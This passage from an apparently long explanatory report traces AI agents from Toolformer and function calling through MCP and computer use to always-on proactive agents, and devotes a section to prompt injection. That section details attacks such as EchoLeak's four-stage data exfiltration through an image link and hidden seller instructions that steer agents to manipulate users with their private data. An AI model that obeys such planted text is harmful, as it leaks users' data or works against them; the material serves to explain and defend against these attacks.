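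A higher threshold gave better examples but fewer of them. At 1.0, the filter kept about 20,600 texts with calendar calls. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept about 61,800, and 2.0 only about 3,000. Useful calculator calls were so rare that the researchers used 0.5 for that tool, which still left only 3,680 examples from more than a million documents.

The trained model, Toolformer, did much better than GPT-3 on arithmetic problems and questions about dates, even though GPT-3 had about 25 times as many weights. It did worse on general trivia:

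| Test | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Questions about dates | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Trivia | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

Toolformer had only a simple Wikipedia search for the trivia questions, and it could not rephrase a query that found nothing useful. It also could not feed one tool's result into another, because GPT-J had generated each call in the training examples independently of the others. To find a footballer's current team, for example, it would have needed to get the date from the calendar and then ask the question-answering system about the player's team on that date. The researchers also limited it to one call per question so that it would not keep making calls indefinitely.

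A model normally starts a tool call only when that is the most probable next step. To increase tool use, Toolformer started one whenever a call was among the ten most probable next steps. On one set of factual statements, this raised its use of tools from 40% to 98% of cases and its accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5%. Under the normal rule, the model tended to call a tool on statements it would otherwise have got wrong, but it lost that selectivity under the looser rule.

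All five tools only supplied information, so the researchers could safely run huge numbers of trial calls. The method wouldn't transfer easily to a tool that sends email. Running every candidate call would send strangers many unwanted emails, and an email can be worth sending even if it doesn't help predict the next sentence on a web page.

### From plugins to a common standard

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023) announced the first tools for ChatGPT. Outside companies built plugins for tasks such as booking travel, ordering groceries and reserving restaurant tables. OpenAI provided a web browser and a tool for running code. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and the software placed a description of each one in the model's context window. A plugin could act on a user's behalf, but only "in response to a user's explicit request". OpenAI prevented its browser from submitting forms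 and its code tool from accessing the internet.

In June, OpenAI offered developers the same ability for their own programs. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes models trained to detect when a request needs a function and to write the call in JSON, a standard data format. Given the request "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday", the model produces a call to an email function with an address and a message. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the launch, Willison called the feature "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". With function calling, however, developers no longer had to write examples for each task or pick actions out of free-form text.

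Training has made calls much more dependable since then. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, describes a strict mode that forces every call to match the tool's description. This guarantees only the form of a call, so a valid call can still name the wrong recipient. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email or buying something.

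Developers still had to write a separate connector for each combination of AI product and outside service. To connect 10 AI products to 50 services, they might need 500 connectors. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a common standard. The owner of a service writes one program, called a server, that offers the service's data and functions in the standard form. Any AI product with a matching client can then use that server, so connecting the same 10 products to 50 services takes only 10 clients and 50 servers.

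Anthropic's competitors adopted the standard too. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported 10,000 active servers by then, and support in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building servers and clients, four times as many as at the start of the year.

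Tool calls are a better measure of use than downloads, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls made through OpenAI in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The figure covers only one company and doesn't show how many calls there were in January, but such growth suggests that agents were using outside services far more.

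Tool descriptions take up space in the context window, which limits how many tools a model can use well at once. OpenAI's guide suggests making fewer than 20 available at the start of a turn. Newer models can search for other tools and load their descriptions only when they need them.

A single standard also makes it much easier to connect an agent to both the calendar and the accounts it would need to find a missing invoice, but it doesn't prompt the agent to look for one.

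### Operating a screen and mouse

Many programs and websites have no connector. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could use software through its ordinary on-screen interface. The loop is the same as before. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking at a position or typing text. The harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot.

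This lets a model use nearly any software a person can, but it makes the model's actions harder for the harness to check. When a model calls a function named "send invoice", the harness can identify the action from the name. A click at a point 400 pixels across and 600 down might send the invoice, cancel it or do nothing, depending on what is on the screen. That makes a simple rule such as "ask the user before sending anything" difficult for the harness to enforce, so developers rely more on the model to recognise an important step and ask.

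OpenAI's product of this type, Operator, could scroll, click and type on websites but was poor at long analysis. Its deep research product could write a detailed report but could not log in to a site or use its controls. OpenAI found that many people were giving Operator jobs that suited deep research better. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a system that combined the two. It had its own virtual computer with a browser for pages designed for people, a faster text-only browser, and a terminal for running commands. It could also read connected accounts such as Gmail. In a single job, it might download a file, process it with a command and check the result on screen.

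OpenAI trained the model to ask permission before steps with real consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse bank transfers. Users had to watch while it did certain critical tasks, including sending email. The launch post's description of ChatGPT as "proactively choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills" refers to how the agent does a job the user has ordered. Users could also schedule it to repeat a finished job, such as writing a report every Monday.

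Its results on office work were mixed. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 editing tasks based on real spreadsheets, it scored 45.5%, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. These figures date from July 2025, and newer agents are much more capable.

### Why length is difficult

Toolformer could make one call. ReAct gave up on a factual question after seven steps, while ChatGPT agent could work through an entire job and send a notification to the user's phone when it finished. Long runs demand much more reliability. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q* and can never recover from a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps is

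$$P(\text{success}) = q^n$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes a 10-step job 90% of the time but a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the 100-step job 90% of the time. This gain of 0.9 percentage points cuts the error rate to a tenth, which makes the longest job the agent can finish at least half the time about ten times as long, up from 68 steps to 692.

Real agents often recover from mistakes, and then they do better than the formula predicts. The calendar agent had a good chance of recovering when it hit the guest limit because the harness returned an error. If it had booked the wrong Monday, the calendar would have confirmed the event without returning an error.

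The time a skilled person would need is a more useful measure of a task than the number of steps, because one agent may use ten clicks where another uses a single function call. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on professional tasks that took people varying amounts of time, such as comparing urgent-care providers or finding suitable water wells for a hydrogen plant. Experts judged its work as good as or better than a skilled person's in roughly half the cases. That is a striking result for 2025, but OpenAI designed the test, and the overall figure doesn't show how quickly success fell as the tasks got longer.

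### More choices that nobody asked for

Longer jobs usually come with less detailed instructions, because someone who has to specify every step of a two-hour job may as well do much of it themselves. The agent therefore has to fill in what the request leaves out.

The calendar examples show this on a small scale. One user asks for a 30-minute meeting with two named people at 10 a.m. on a given date, so the model has little to choose except the title. Another asks for a planning session that avoids conflicts, which leaves the time open. The model picked 10 a.m., but 9 a.m. or 4 p.m. would have met the request equally well, and the user may have been keeping the morning free for other work. A third user asks for a team meeting every Monday for four weeks. The model can create one repeating event or four separate ones, which look the same on the calendar but behave differently when someone tries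 to move them.

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT agent suggests a much more open request: "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". The agent has to choose the dishes, shop, brands and quantities, and decide what to do if the shop has no miso. It asks before it pays, but by then the user is approving a full basket. The user sees few of the choices behind it, so a vegetarian might notice the salmon but miss the fish stock in the soup.

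The agent is still not proactive, because the user asked for breakfast and Tang and colleagues' definition excludes choices about how to carry out requested work. But it now needs some of the same judgement as a proactive system, because it has to infer from incomplete evidence what the user would want and decide which choices are important enough to ask about. It is also harder to tell where the request ends. Buying a rice cooker might be part of the job if the user doesn't seem to own one, but signing the user up for a weekly delivery would not be.

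## Attacks through retrieved text, 2022–2026

An agent that reads a user's email also reads messages from strangers. If a message contains an instruction for the agent, the agent may follow it as though the user had typed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, a term the software developer Simon Willison coined in 2022, according to VentureBeat.

The weakness arises because, before each step, the harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned into one sequence of tokens. It can label where each part came from, but the labels are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Language models can't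 receive commands and data separately, as databases can. Programmers use that separation to avoid a similar problem in databases, so that a customer name that looks like a command is treated only as data.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instructions, usually to get around the developer's rules. For example, a customer might try to talk a shop's chatbot into a discount it isn't supposed to give. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that someone else's system will retrieve. The user is then the victim, and the attacker doesn't need access to the user's account.

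Greshake and colleagues' targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page the user had open in Edge. Instructions on the page could change Bing Chat's behaviour even when the user could not see them. The researchers also listed emails, code libraries, personal documents and images as possible routes for such attacks.

Indirect attacks now succeed far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. One likely reason is that retrieved text often contains legitimate requests, such as a client's email asking for an invoice in euros, and an agent that ignored them all would be of little use.

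### What each new ability adds

If an AI system can only retrieve text, a successful attack produces a bad answer. Greshake and colleagues warned that a hijacked search assistant could misreport a document, hide sources or recommend a scam website. This can cause serious harm, but only if the user believes the answer and acts on it.

With tools, a hijacked email assistant can forward private messages itself, or send the attack to the user's contacts, whose own assistants may do the same. If the agent keeps a memory, the planted text can be saved there and affect later sessions. The attacker doesn't have to plan every step, because a capable model can work out the details from a goal.

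An attack on a proactive agent doesn't require the user to be present. An attacker who targets a reactive agent has to wait until the user asks it to read the poisoned text. A proactive agent routinely checks new mail, and an incoming message may start a run, so the attacker can choose when the attack happens.

The results of an attack are also harder to spot when the agent's assignment is broad. If the translator asks for a summary of the day's mail and the agent changes a client's bank details, something has clearly gone wrong. But an unexpected change to the accounts could be part of the agent's job if the translator has told it to look after the business.

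### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

The agent that finds the missing invoice has all three. It reads the accounts, reads email from clients and strangers, and can send email. Removing any one would prevent this kind of theft but would also stop the agent from doing its job.

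Meta turned the list into a design rule. As Help Net Security describes it, an agent may have any two of the abilities without human approval, but a person must approve the actions of an agent with all three. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Of these, 98 combined access to private data and untrusted content with the ability to take outbound actions, so they would need human approval under Meta's rule.

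The conditions concern theft, so an agent that lacks one of them can still do other kinds of damage. If an agent reads untrusted text and can delete files, an attacker can use it to delete them even if the agent cannot send data out.

### EchoLeak

A way out can also be hard to recognise. In 2025, the security group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) sets out the attack in four stages:

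1. An outsider sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question that involves sensitive information.
3. Copilot retrieves the email along with the relevant material, and its answer includes a link to an image. The image's web address contains some of the private data.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which delivers the data to the attacker.

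Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The employee still has to use Copilot, which was reactive here. An assistant that read new mail on its own could remove that requirement.

The attack had to get past three defences: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from Copilot's output, and a browser restriction that blocked content from unapproved domains. It did not require Copilot to call an email tool, because displaying an answer was enough to send the data out.

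### Turning a proactive agent into a salesperson

An attack can also succeed without stealing anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied what happens when a company that knows nothing about the user hides instructions for AI agents in its product description. The user's agent does have information about the user.

Their model of a proactive agent has three steps. At time *t*, the agent has an observation of its surroundings, *o*<sub>t</sub>, and a history of earlier interactions, *H*<sub>t</sub>. It also has permission to read the user's private information, *Z*. It computes

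$$w_t = W(o_t, H_t), \qquad \tilde{Z}_t = R(o_t, H_t, Z), \qquad P_t = \pi(o_t, H_t, \tilde{Z}_t)$$

The agent uses *W* to decide whether to step in, *R* to select the private information that seems relevant, and π to write a proposal. Suppose the translator's laptop keeps crashing. The agent decides to step in, looks up the translator's budget and software, and suggests a replacement. It reads the seller's text when it compares laptops.

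The planted instructions pushed the agent to favour the seller's product, justify it with the user's private information, and offer help using the product afterwards. They contained no personal details, so the same text worked on different users.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 144 decisions for each combination of conditions. Each decision offered three options, and the attacker's option always met the user's basic requirements, though it was sometimes worse value than the others. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six other language-model setups, one of which also used GPT-5, played the user. The researchers ran the test in three simulated environments. In PARE, the assistant reads notes while the user works; in TGL, a separate program decides whether to wake the assistant; and in ProPerSim, the assistant retrieves memories of the user.

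| Environment | User chose the attacker's option, ordinary description | User chose it, with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Personal reasons based on private information made the attack much more effective. In PARE, with GPT-5 acting as the user, instructions that only favoured the product raised its share from 11.8% to 43.8%, and adding the use of private information raised it to 79.9%. Adding offers of help instead lowered the share to 34.0%, even though the agent recommended the product almost every time.

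To check whether users accepted proposals just because they were longer, Wang and colleagues showed simulated users different versions of 43 proposals. Lengthening the impersonal version from 446 words to 970 raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%. The personalised version had 338 words, and users accepted it 90.7% of the time.

Another test allowed up to five exchanges about requests such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work. Users fully agreed to 24% of the attacker's requests, compared with 8% without an attack. The difference is only four cases out of 25, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

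Real people may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, and GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. The study also didn't test any defences. But it does establish a kind of harm that Willison's conditions don't cover. The private information never reaches the seller, the agent never exceeds its permissions, and the user makes the final decision. Requiring the user's approval wouldn't solve the problem, because the seller is trying to get that approval.

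### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to rank the sources of its instructions. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and instructions in a web page or email have no authority of their own. During training, developers give the model conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked source.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way. Its score on conflicts between the developer and the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and its results on science and mathematics questions barely changed. In ordinary conversation, its win rate against the older model o1 fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66.

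This kind of training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but it can't guarantee that the model won't. Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily work better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack in three of four tests. Thousands of successful attacks may be variations on a single trick, so a model trained on them can learn to resist that trick and remain open to others.

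### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design, is meant to limit what an attack can do even when it fools a model. One model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools, and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an address.

Suppose the translator asks the agent to send an invoice to the address in the client's latest email. The planning model writes a program that fetches the email, gets the address and sends the invoice. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program has no such step.

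The email could still make the reading model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of information with its origin and checks a set of rules before every tool call. A rule might require the translator's approval before the agent sends anything to an address it found in an email.

Someone has to write those rules so that they stop attacks without blocking ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also objects to the design's use of a restricted form of Python, because some features of that language make it hard to determine before a program runs where information might flow. The paper recommends a simpler language built for security.

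CaMeL works best when the request contains enough information to write the plan, but a proactive agent looking for "anything that needs attention" can't know what to do until it has read the mail. A developer could let the model that reads the mail choose from a short list of safe tasks, such as drafting a reply or proposing a meeting. That would limit the damage an attack could do, but also the problems the agent could handle. CaMeL is also little help against a slanted product description, because an agent comparing products has to use the sellers' information.

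### Filters and approvals

Other defences check the model's input or output. A filter can scan retrieved text for suspicious instructions, although EchoLeak shows that an attack can get past it. Zorz describes a stricter filter that blocked attacks but also blocked most of the work the user wanted done.

Checking an AI's actions as well as the text it reads can protect it better. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.70% of the time without extra safeguards. When Anthropic added checks on the text Claude read and a separate classifier that reviewed risky actions, no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios.

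The last defence is usually the user, whose approval the harness can require before a payment or an email to a new address. The harness should show the actual recipient and contents, because a hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly. Approval only helps if the user reads the request properly and the request comes in time. In the 100-agent assessment covered by Help Net Security, 38% of the agents completed irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond.

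### Attack success rates in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time, and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several families of models, so defending against them may require more than fixing flaws specific to one model.

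Newer models are more resistant. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Space Lab gives results for one set of its attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another:

| Attack set | Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
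| 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. Both are large improvements on Sol.

OpenAI's own tests found a lower rate for Astra, with indirect attacks succeeding 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for Sol. However, OpenAI generated those attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train Astra's defences, so Gray Swan's attacks are probably a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar ones.

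Small rates matter because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts 3.0%, above the measured 2.0%, probably because the successes clustered in a few weak scenarios. At 0.2% per email, an attacker would need about 350 independent attempts for an even chance of success. Sending that many emails costs almost nothing, and an always-on agent might read them all.

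OpenAI tested its always-on dots, which run on Astra, against this kind of persistence. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a separate test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised an email in response to what the dot did, but all 2,638 attempts failed.

These results are impressive, but they can't show that the success rate is zero. If the 16,600 emails were independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,500, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who emailed a million dots would hijack about 180 of them.

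Human testers found weaknesses that these automated tests did not. They posed as coworkers, online marketplaces and other agents, and their early attempts exposed problems with how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities. Exploiting these typically took a lot of preparation and either advanced techniques or a user who had given the dot very broad permission to act.

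## Systems that start work without a request, 2023–2026

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop and let it set its own tasks. Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

A user gave AutoGPT a name, a role and up to five goals, such as finding out which translation agencies pay on time and writing a report about them. At each step, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. AutoGPT ran the command and returned the result to GPT-4, which revised its plan. By default, the user approved every command, but a "continuous" mode skipped the approvals.

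AutoGPT rarely finished a substantial job. GPT-4's context window held about 8,000 tokens, so the record of earlier steps soon dropped out. AutoGPT kept older notes in a separate store, but when it failed to retrieve the right ones, the model repeated searches it had already done. Vague goals included no test for completion, so the model could keep dividing a task into smaller ones. At GPT-4's original price, each step that filled the context window cost about 25 cents, and fifty unproductive steps of that size cost more than $12.

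Even when AutoGPT worked, it did nothing until someone typed in its goals. An agent that starts work without a request also needs something to trigger it while the user is doing something else.

### Clocks and incoming messages

OpenAI launched a test version of scheduled tasks in ChatGPT on 14 January 2025 (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Enhances ChatGPT with Proactive Task Management Features*). These tasks could send reminders, repeat a prompt on a schedule and check for changes.

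According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can now type "Let me know when my package is delivered", and ChatGPT will check Gmail every hour. A task like this can use information from its earlier runs and stop when the package arrives. Other tasks start when something happens in a connected account, such as a new email from a particular sender or a message in a Slack channel. The user reviews the trigger, any extra condition and the instructions in advance. These event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour.

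An event trigger responds sooner than a scheduled check and wastes fewer runs. An email that arrives at a random moment waits half an hour, on average, for an hourly check. An hourly task tracking a package that takes five days to arrive runs 120 times to detect one delivery, and OpenAI warns that a run can count against the user's allowance even when there is nothing to report.

Nearly all of these tasks are reactive, because the user has asked for each one. The exception is a task called "Weekly finances update", which ChatGPT may create when a user connects a bank account. The help page has an entry for people wondering why they received one. They didn't ask for it, and the model didn't infer that they needed it. OpenAI made it a default setting in advance for everyone who connected an account. A company can use default settings to send people a lot of unrequested material without any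 proactive AI.

### ChatGPT Pulse

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced Pulse on 25 September 2025 with the words "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Overnight, Pulse went through the user's past chats, feedback and saved memories and did some research, then delivered a set of updates in the morning. OpenAI's examples, quoted in Windows Central (2025), included ideas for a quick dinner and next steps in triathlon training. Users could also connect their email and calendar.

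The clock determined only when Pulse worked. Users could steer it by telling it what they found useful, but on a given night it could pick a subject that nobody had mentioned, so part of its work was proactive. It only made suggestions, and a bad one wasted a few seconds of the reader's time.

Some people doubted that they needed OpenAI's Pulse, and VentureBeat reported a worry that its updates would distract users and cancel out the benefit of having an agent. OpenAI later retired Pulse and folded it into scheduled tasks, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. Users normally set up a scheduled task by describing what they want, so the change gave them back much of the choice of subject.

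### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw, which became popular in early 2026, is a free personal agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Its harness runs the model at regular intervals, every 30 minutes by default. Its developers call each run a heartbeat. The model reads a short checklist and looks for anything that needs attention. If it finds nothing, it replies with a fixed all-clear phrase, which the harness hides from the user.

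A language model always produces some text when it runs, so without that hidden reply to report that all is well, it would tend to find something to tell the user 48 times a day. With the hidden reply, the user gets no message when nothing needs attention, though the model still runs 48 times a day.

How proactive the agent is depends on its checklist. "See whether the landlord has replied" is a standing order, while "look for anything urgent" leaves most of the decision to the model. A heartbeat gives the model regular chances to take the initiative, but it may not be able to tell what would be useful. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Anticipate and Learn* that OpenClaw and a similar agent called Hermes still act largely on schedules, routines and instructions that users have set up, and seldom on needs the agents have anticipated.

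### Codex and the difference between lasting and starting

OpenClaw's success set off a race to build always-on agents. In August 2026, the magazine Wired found unreleased features in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* describes two of them. "Persistent mode" would keep Codex working until the user put it to sleep. "Proactivity" would have it create follow-up tasks for itself after finishing its assigned task.

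These are separate abilities, and the code handled them separately. With only the first, Codex could work all night on a difficult bug but would have nothing to do once it was fixed. This would still be useful, since users had complained that Codex stopped before finishing, but it would only be doing work they had requested. Pulse, in contrast, chose its own subjects but worked in one limited burst a night.

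An agent that creates its own follow-up tasks and never stops can keep following up on its follow-ups, a problem that neither feature causes alone. Suppose the user wants 80% of the follow-ups to a wanted task and none of the follow-ups to an unwanted one. The chance that the user wants the fifth follow-up in a chain is then 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. Even an agent that does every task perfectly could spend much of the night on work that its user will throw away.

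### Muse and dots

Meta released Muse, a personal agent mainly for consumers, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* cites one reporter who found it useful for comparing products and getting quick answers to complicated questions, though it made occasional mistakes. Muse reached the top of the free-app charts in the United States and Canada. The Indian Express cites an estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower of 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks. The estimate doesn't measure how many people connected their email and let the agent act.

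OpenAI's *Introducing dots* followed on 29 September. OpenAI aimed dots more at workplaces, and at first offered them only on its more expensive plans. Each dot has its own cloud computer with a browser, and at launch could connect to more than 4,000 apps. It remembers what it learns from conversations and connected apps, so a user can begin a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. Search Engine Journal noted at launch that disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had already saved from it, and that users could not view or edit individual memories.

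Users can prompt a dot to work by messaging it or scheduling regular checks. According to the launch post, a bug report in Slack is enough to start an investigation inside OpenAI. Dots also have a background mode that OpenAI calls proactive research. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, explained that a dot periodically reviews the information it has about the user, their past conversations and the resources it can reach, then researches how it could be more useful and proposes something. Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports his account and two examples. An engineer at a drone start-up told Embiricos that a dot had detected a service outage, analysed it and brought him information for fixing it before he had noticed the problem. Embiricos also said that an early version warned him about a meeting three minutes before it began.

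OpenAI also published a customer story, *At Holiday Extras, dots get to work before anyone asks*. The day after the British travel company launched a feature in its app, an executive's dot detected the launch, pulled the usage figures from a database and gave him a report he hadn't asked for. The story is marketing, and companies choose favorable examples for marketing. Sabrina Ortiz, a reporter who describes herself as one of the biggest skeptics of such agents, is a more independent source. In Ortiz (2026), *Dots opens up*, she recalls switching on a dot without giving it any instructions and soon getting notifications that "honestly amazed" her.

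On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and turned them on by default for large organisations. By then the plugin catalogue had passed 10,000. The update added a screen where users can see what a dot is working on and watching in the background, and delete tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Ortiz that the first release was limited partly because dots need so much computing power. OpenAI attributes the expansion to more efficient models.

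### The companies' case for proactive assistants

The reasons companies give for this shift are also sales arguments, but some are good. In the Pulse announcement, OpenAI argued that a system that only answers is limited by what people know to ask for and leaves every next step to them. The forgotten invoice supports this, because a freelancer who doesn't remember the invoice can't ask even the most capable assistant to send it.

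*A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, by OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, gives two more of the company's reasons. Simo argues that wealthy people have always had assistants who anticipate their needs, and that AI could offer similar support to everyone else. She says the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. Much of that time must go on cooking and cleaning, which software can't do, so the possible saving is much smaller. She also argues that most people have used only a fraction of what reasoning models can do, partly because they don't know what to ask for.

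At the launch of dots, Altman compared them to a chief of staff or an engineer who takes the initiative, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. These arguments extend Gwern's 2016 economic argument for agents. Once software can do a job in minutes, the slowest part may be waiting for someone to think of the job and write the prompt.

The companies also have commercial reasons. An assistant that shops could earn its maker money, and Infobae reports that OpenAI was in advanced talks with payment processors in October. By December, American users could let a dot check out for them if they approved each purchase. Simo also writes, correctly, that every new stream of data a user connects will create more actions for the assistant to take, which gives OpenAI a reason to encourage people to connect as much as possible.

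### One cycle, from waking to recording

Under the branding, these products do roughly the same thing each time they run:

1. A trigger wakes the system.
2. The system reviews its memory and the accounts it can read.
3. It looks for a need that nobody has asked it to meet.
4. It decides whether to do nothing, prepare something, suggest something or act.
5. It records what it did and how the user responded.

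Oh and colleagues write the cycle as three operations:

$$z_t = R(c_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_t, c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = U(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is all the information available to the system at step *t*, including its memory, the conversation and whatever it has read. *R* turns this into *z*<sub>t</sub>, a description of the situation that includes details such as the user's goals, deadlines and current attention. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, and the system takes one, *a*<sub>t</sub>. The action may be to start, continue or postpone some work, to present a result, or to do nothing more. *U* then adds the action and any new observation, *o*<sub>t+1</sub>, such as the user's reply, to the context for the next step.

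The forgotten invoice fits this pattern. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten the invoice, drafted it and sent it once he agreed, according to the launch post quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). OpenAI gives only that outline, but dots' capabilities and limits suggest how such a case would go.

The trigger was probably a regular review, since a forgotten invoice produces no email or alert. An event-triggered task would miss it unless a related message came in, such as a note from the editor. The dot then needs at least two sources, one showing that the tester delivered the article and another showing no matching invoice. It must also rule out innocent explanations, such as the publication paying automatically or the tester having written the piece as a favour. In either case, the dot should do nothing.

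Proactive research is read-only, so a dot that finds the gap that way can note it but can't send the invoice. Preparing and sending the invoice require a run with wider permissions. OpenAI's rules for actions govern that run, and here the tester had to approve the email. The read-only limit reduces the harm from a mistaken guess, but not the risk that planted text gets into the dot's notes and affects a later run.

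The last step is easy to neglect. If the tester replies that the article was a favour and the dot doesn't record this, the next review will raise the same missing invoice again.

### Five choices for a designer

Oh and colleagues set out five dimensions along which proactive help can vary. The table applies them to the invoice, assuming a dot found it overnight, and to a coding agent that fixes a second defect while making a repair its user requested.

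| Dimension | Options | Forgotten invoice | Second defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Part of the user's current task, or separate from it | Separate | Part of it |
| Anticipation horizon | Needed now, later in this working session, or after it | After it | Now |
| Activation trigger | User's request, outside event, or the agent's own review | Own review | User's request |
| Processing timing | While the user is working, or between sessions | Between sessions | While working |
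| Intervention depth | Prepare, suggest or execute | Suggest | Execute |

The first two dimensions concern what work to look for, the next two concern when to start and do it, and the last concerns how far to go. A designer can mostly set them independently. For example, the same dot could find the invoice at night and send it without asking, or find it during the tester's working day and save a draft without mentioning it.

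Separating the trigger from the timing is particularly useful because a system that notices a need can wait to meet it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent notices at nine in the evening that a researcher's draft lacks a summary and some additional experiments. The researcher is busy and the main experiments are using the graphics processors, so the agent waits until night, when the processors are free. It runs the extra experiments, adds the results to the appendix, and leaves the summary for the researcher to review. Horvitz's formula for whether to act, ask or wait would not produce this plan by itself, because it compares the choices available at a single moment.

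### Working in idle time

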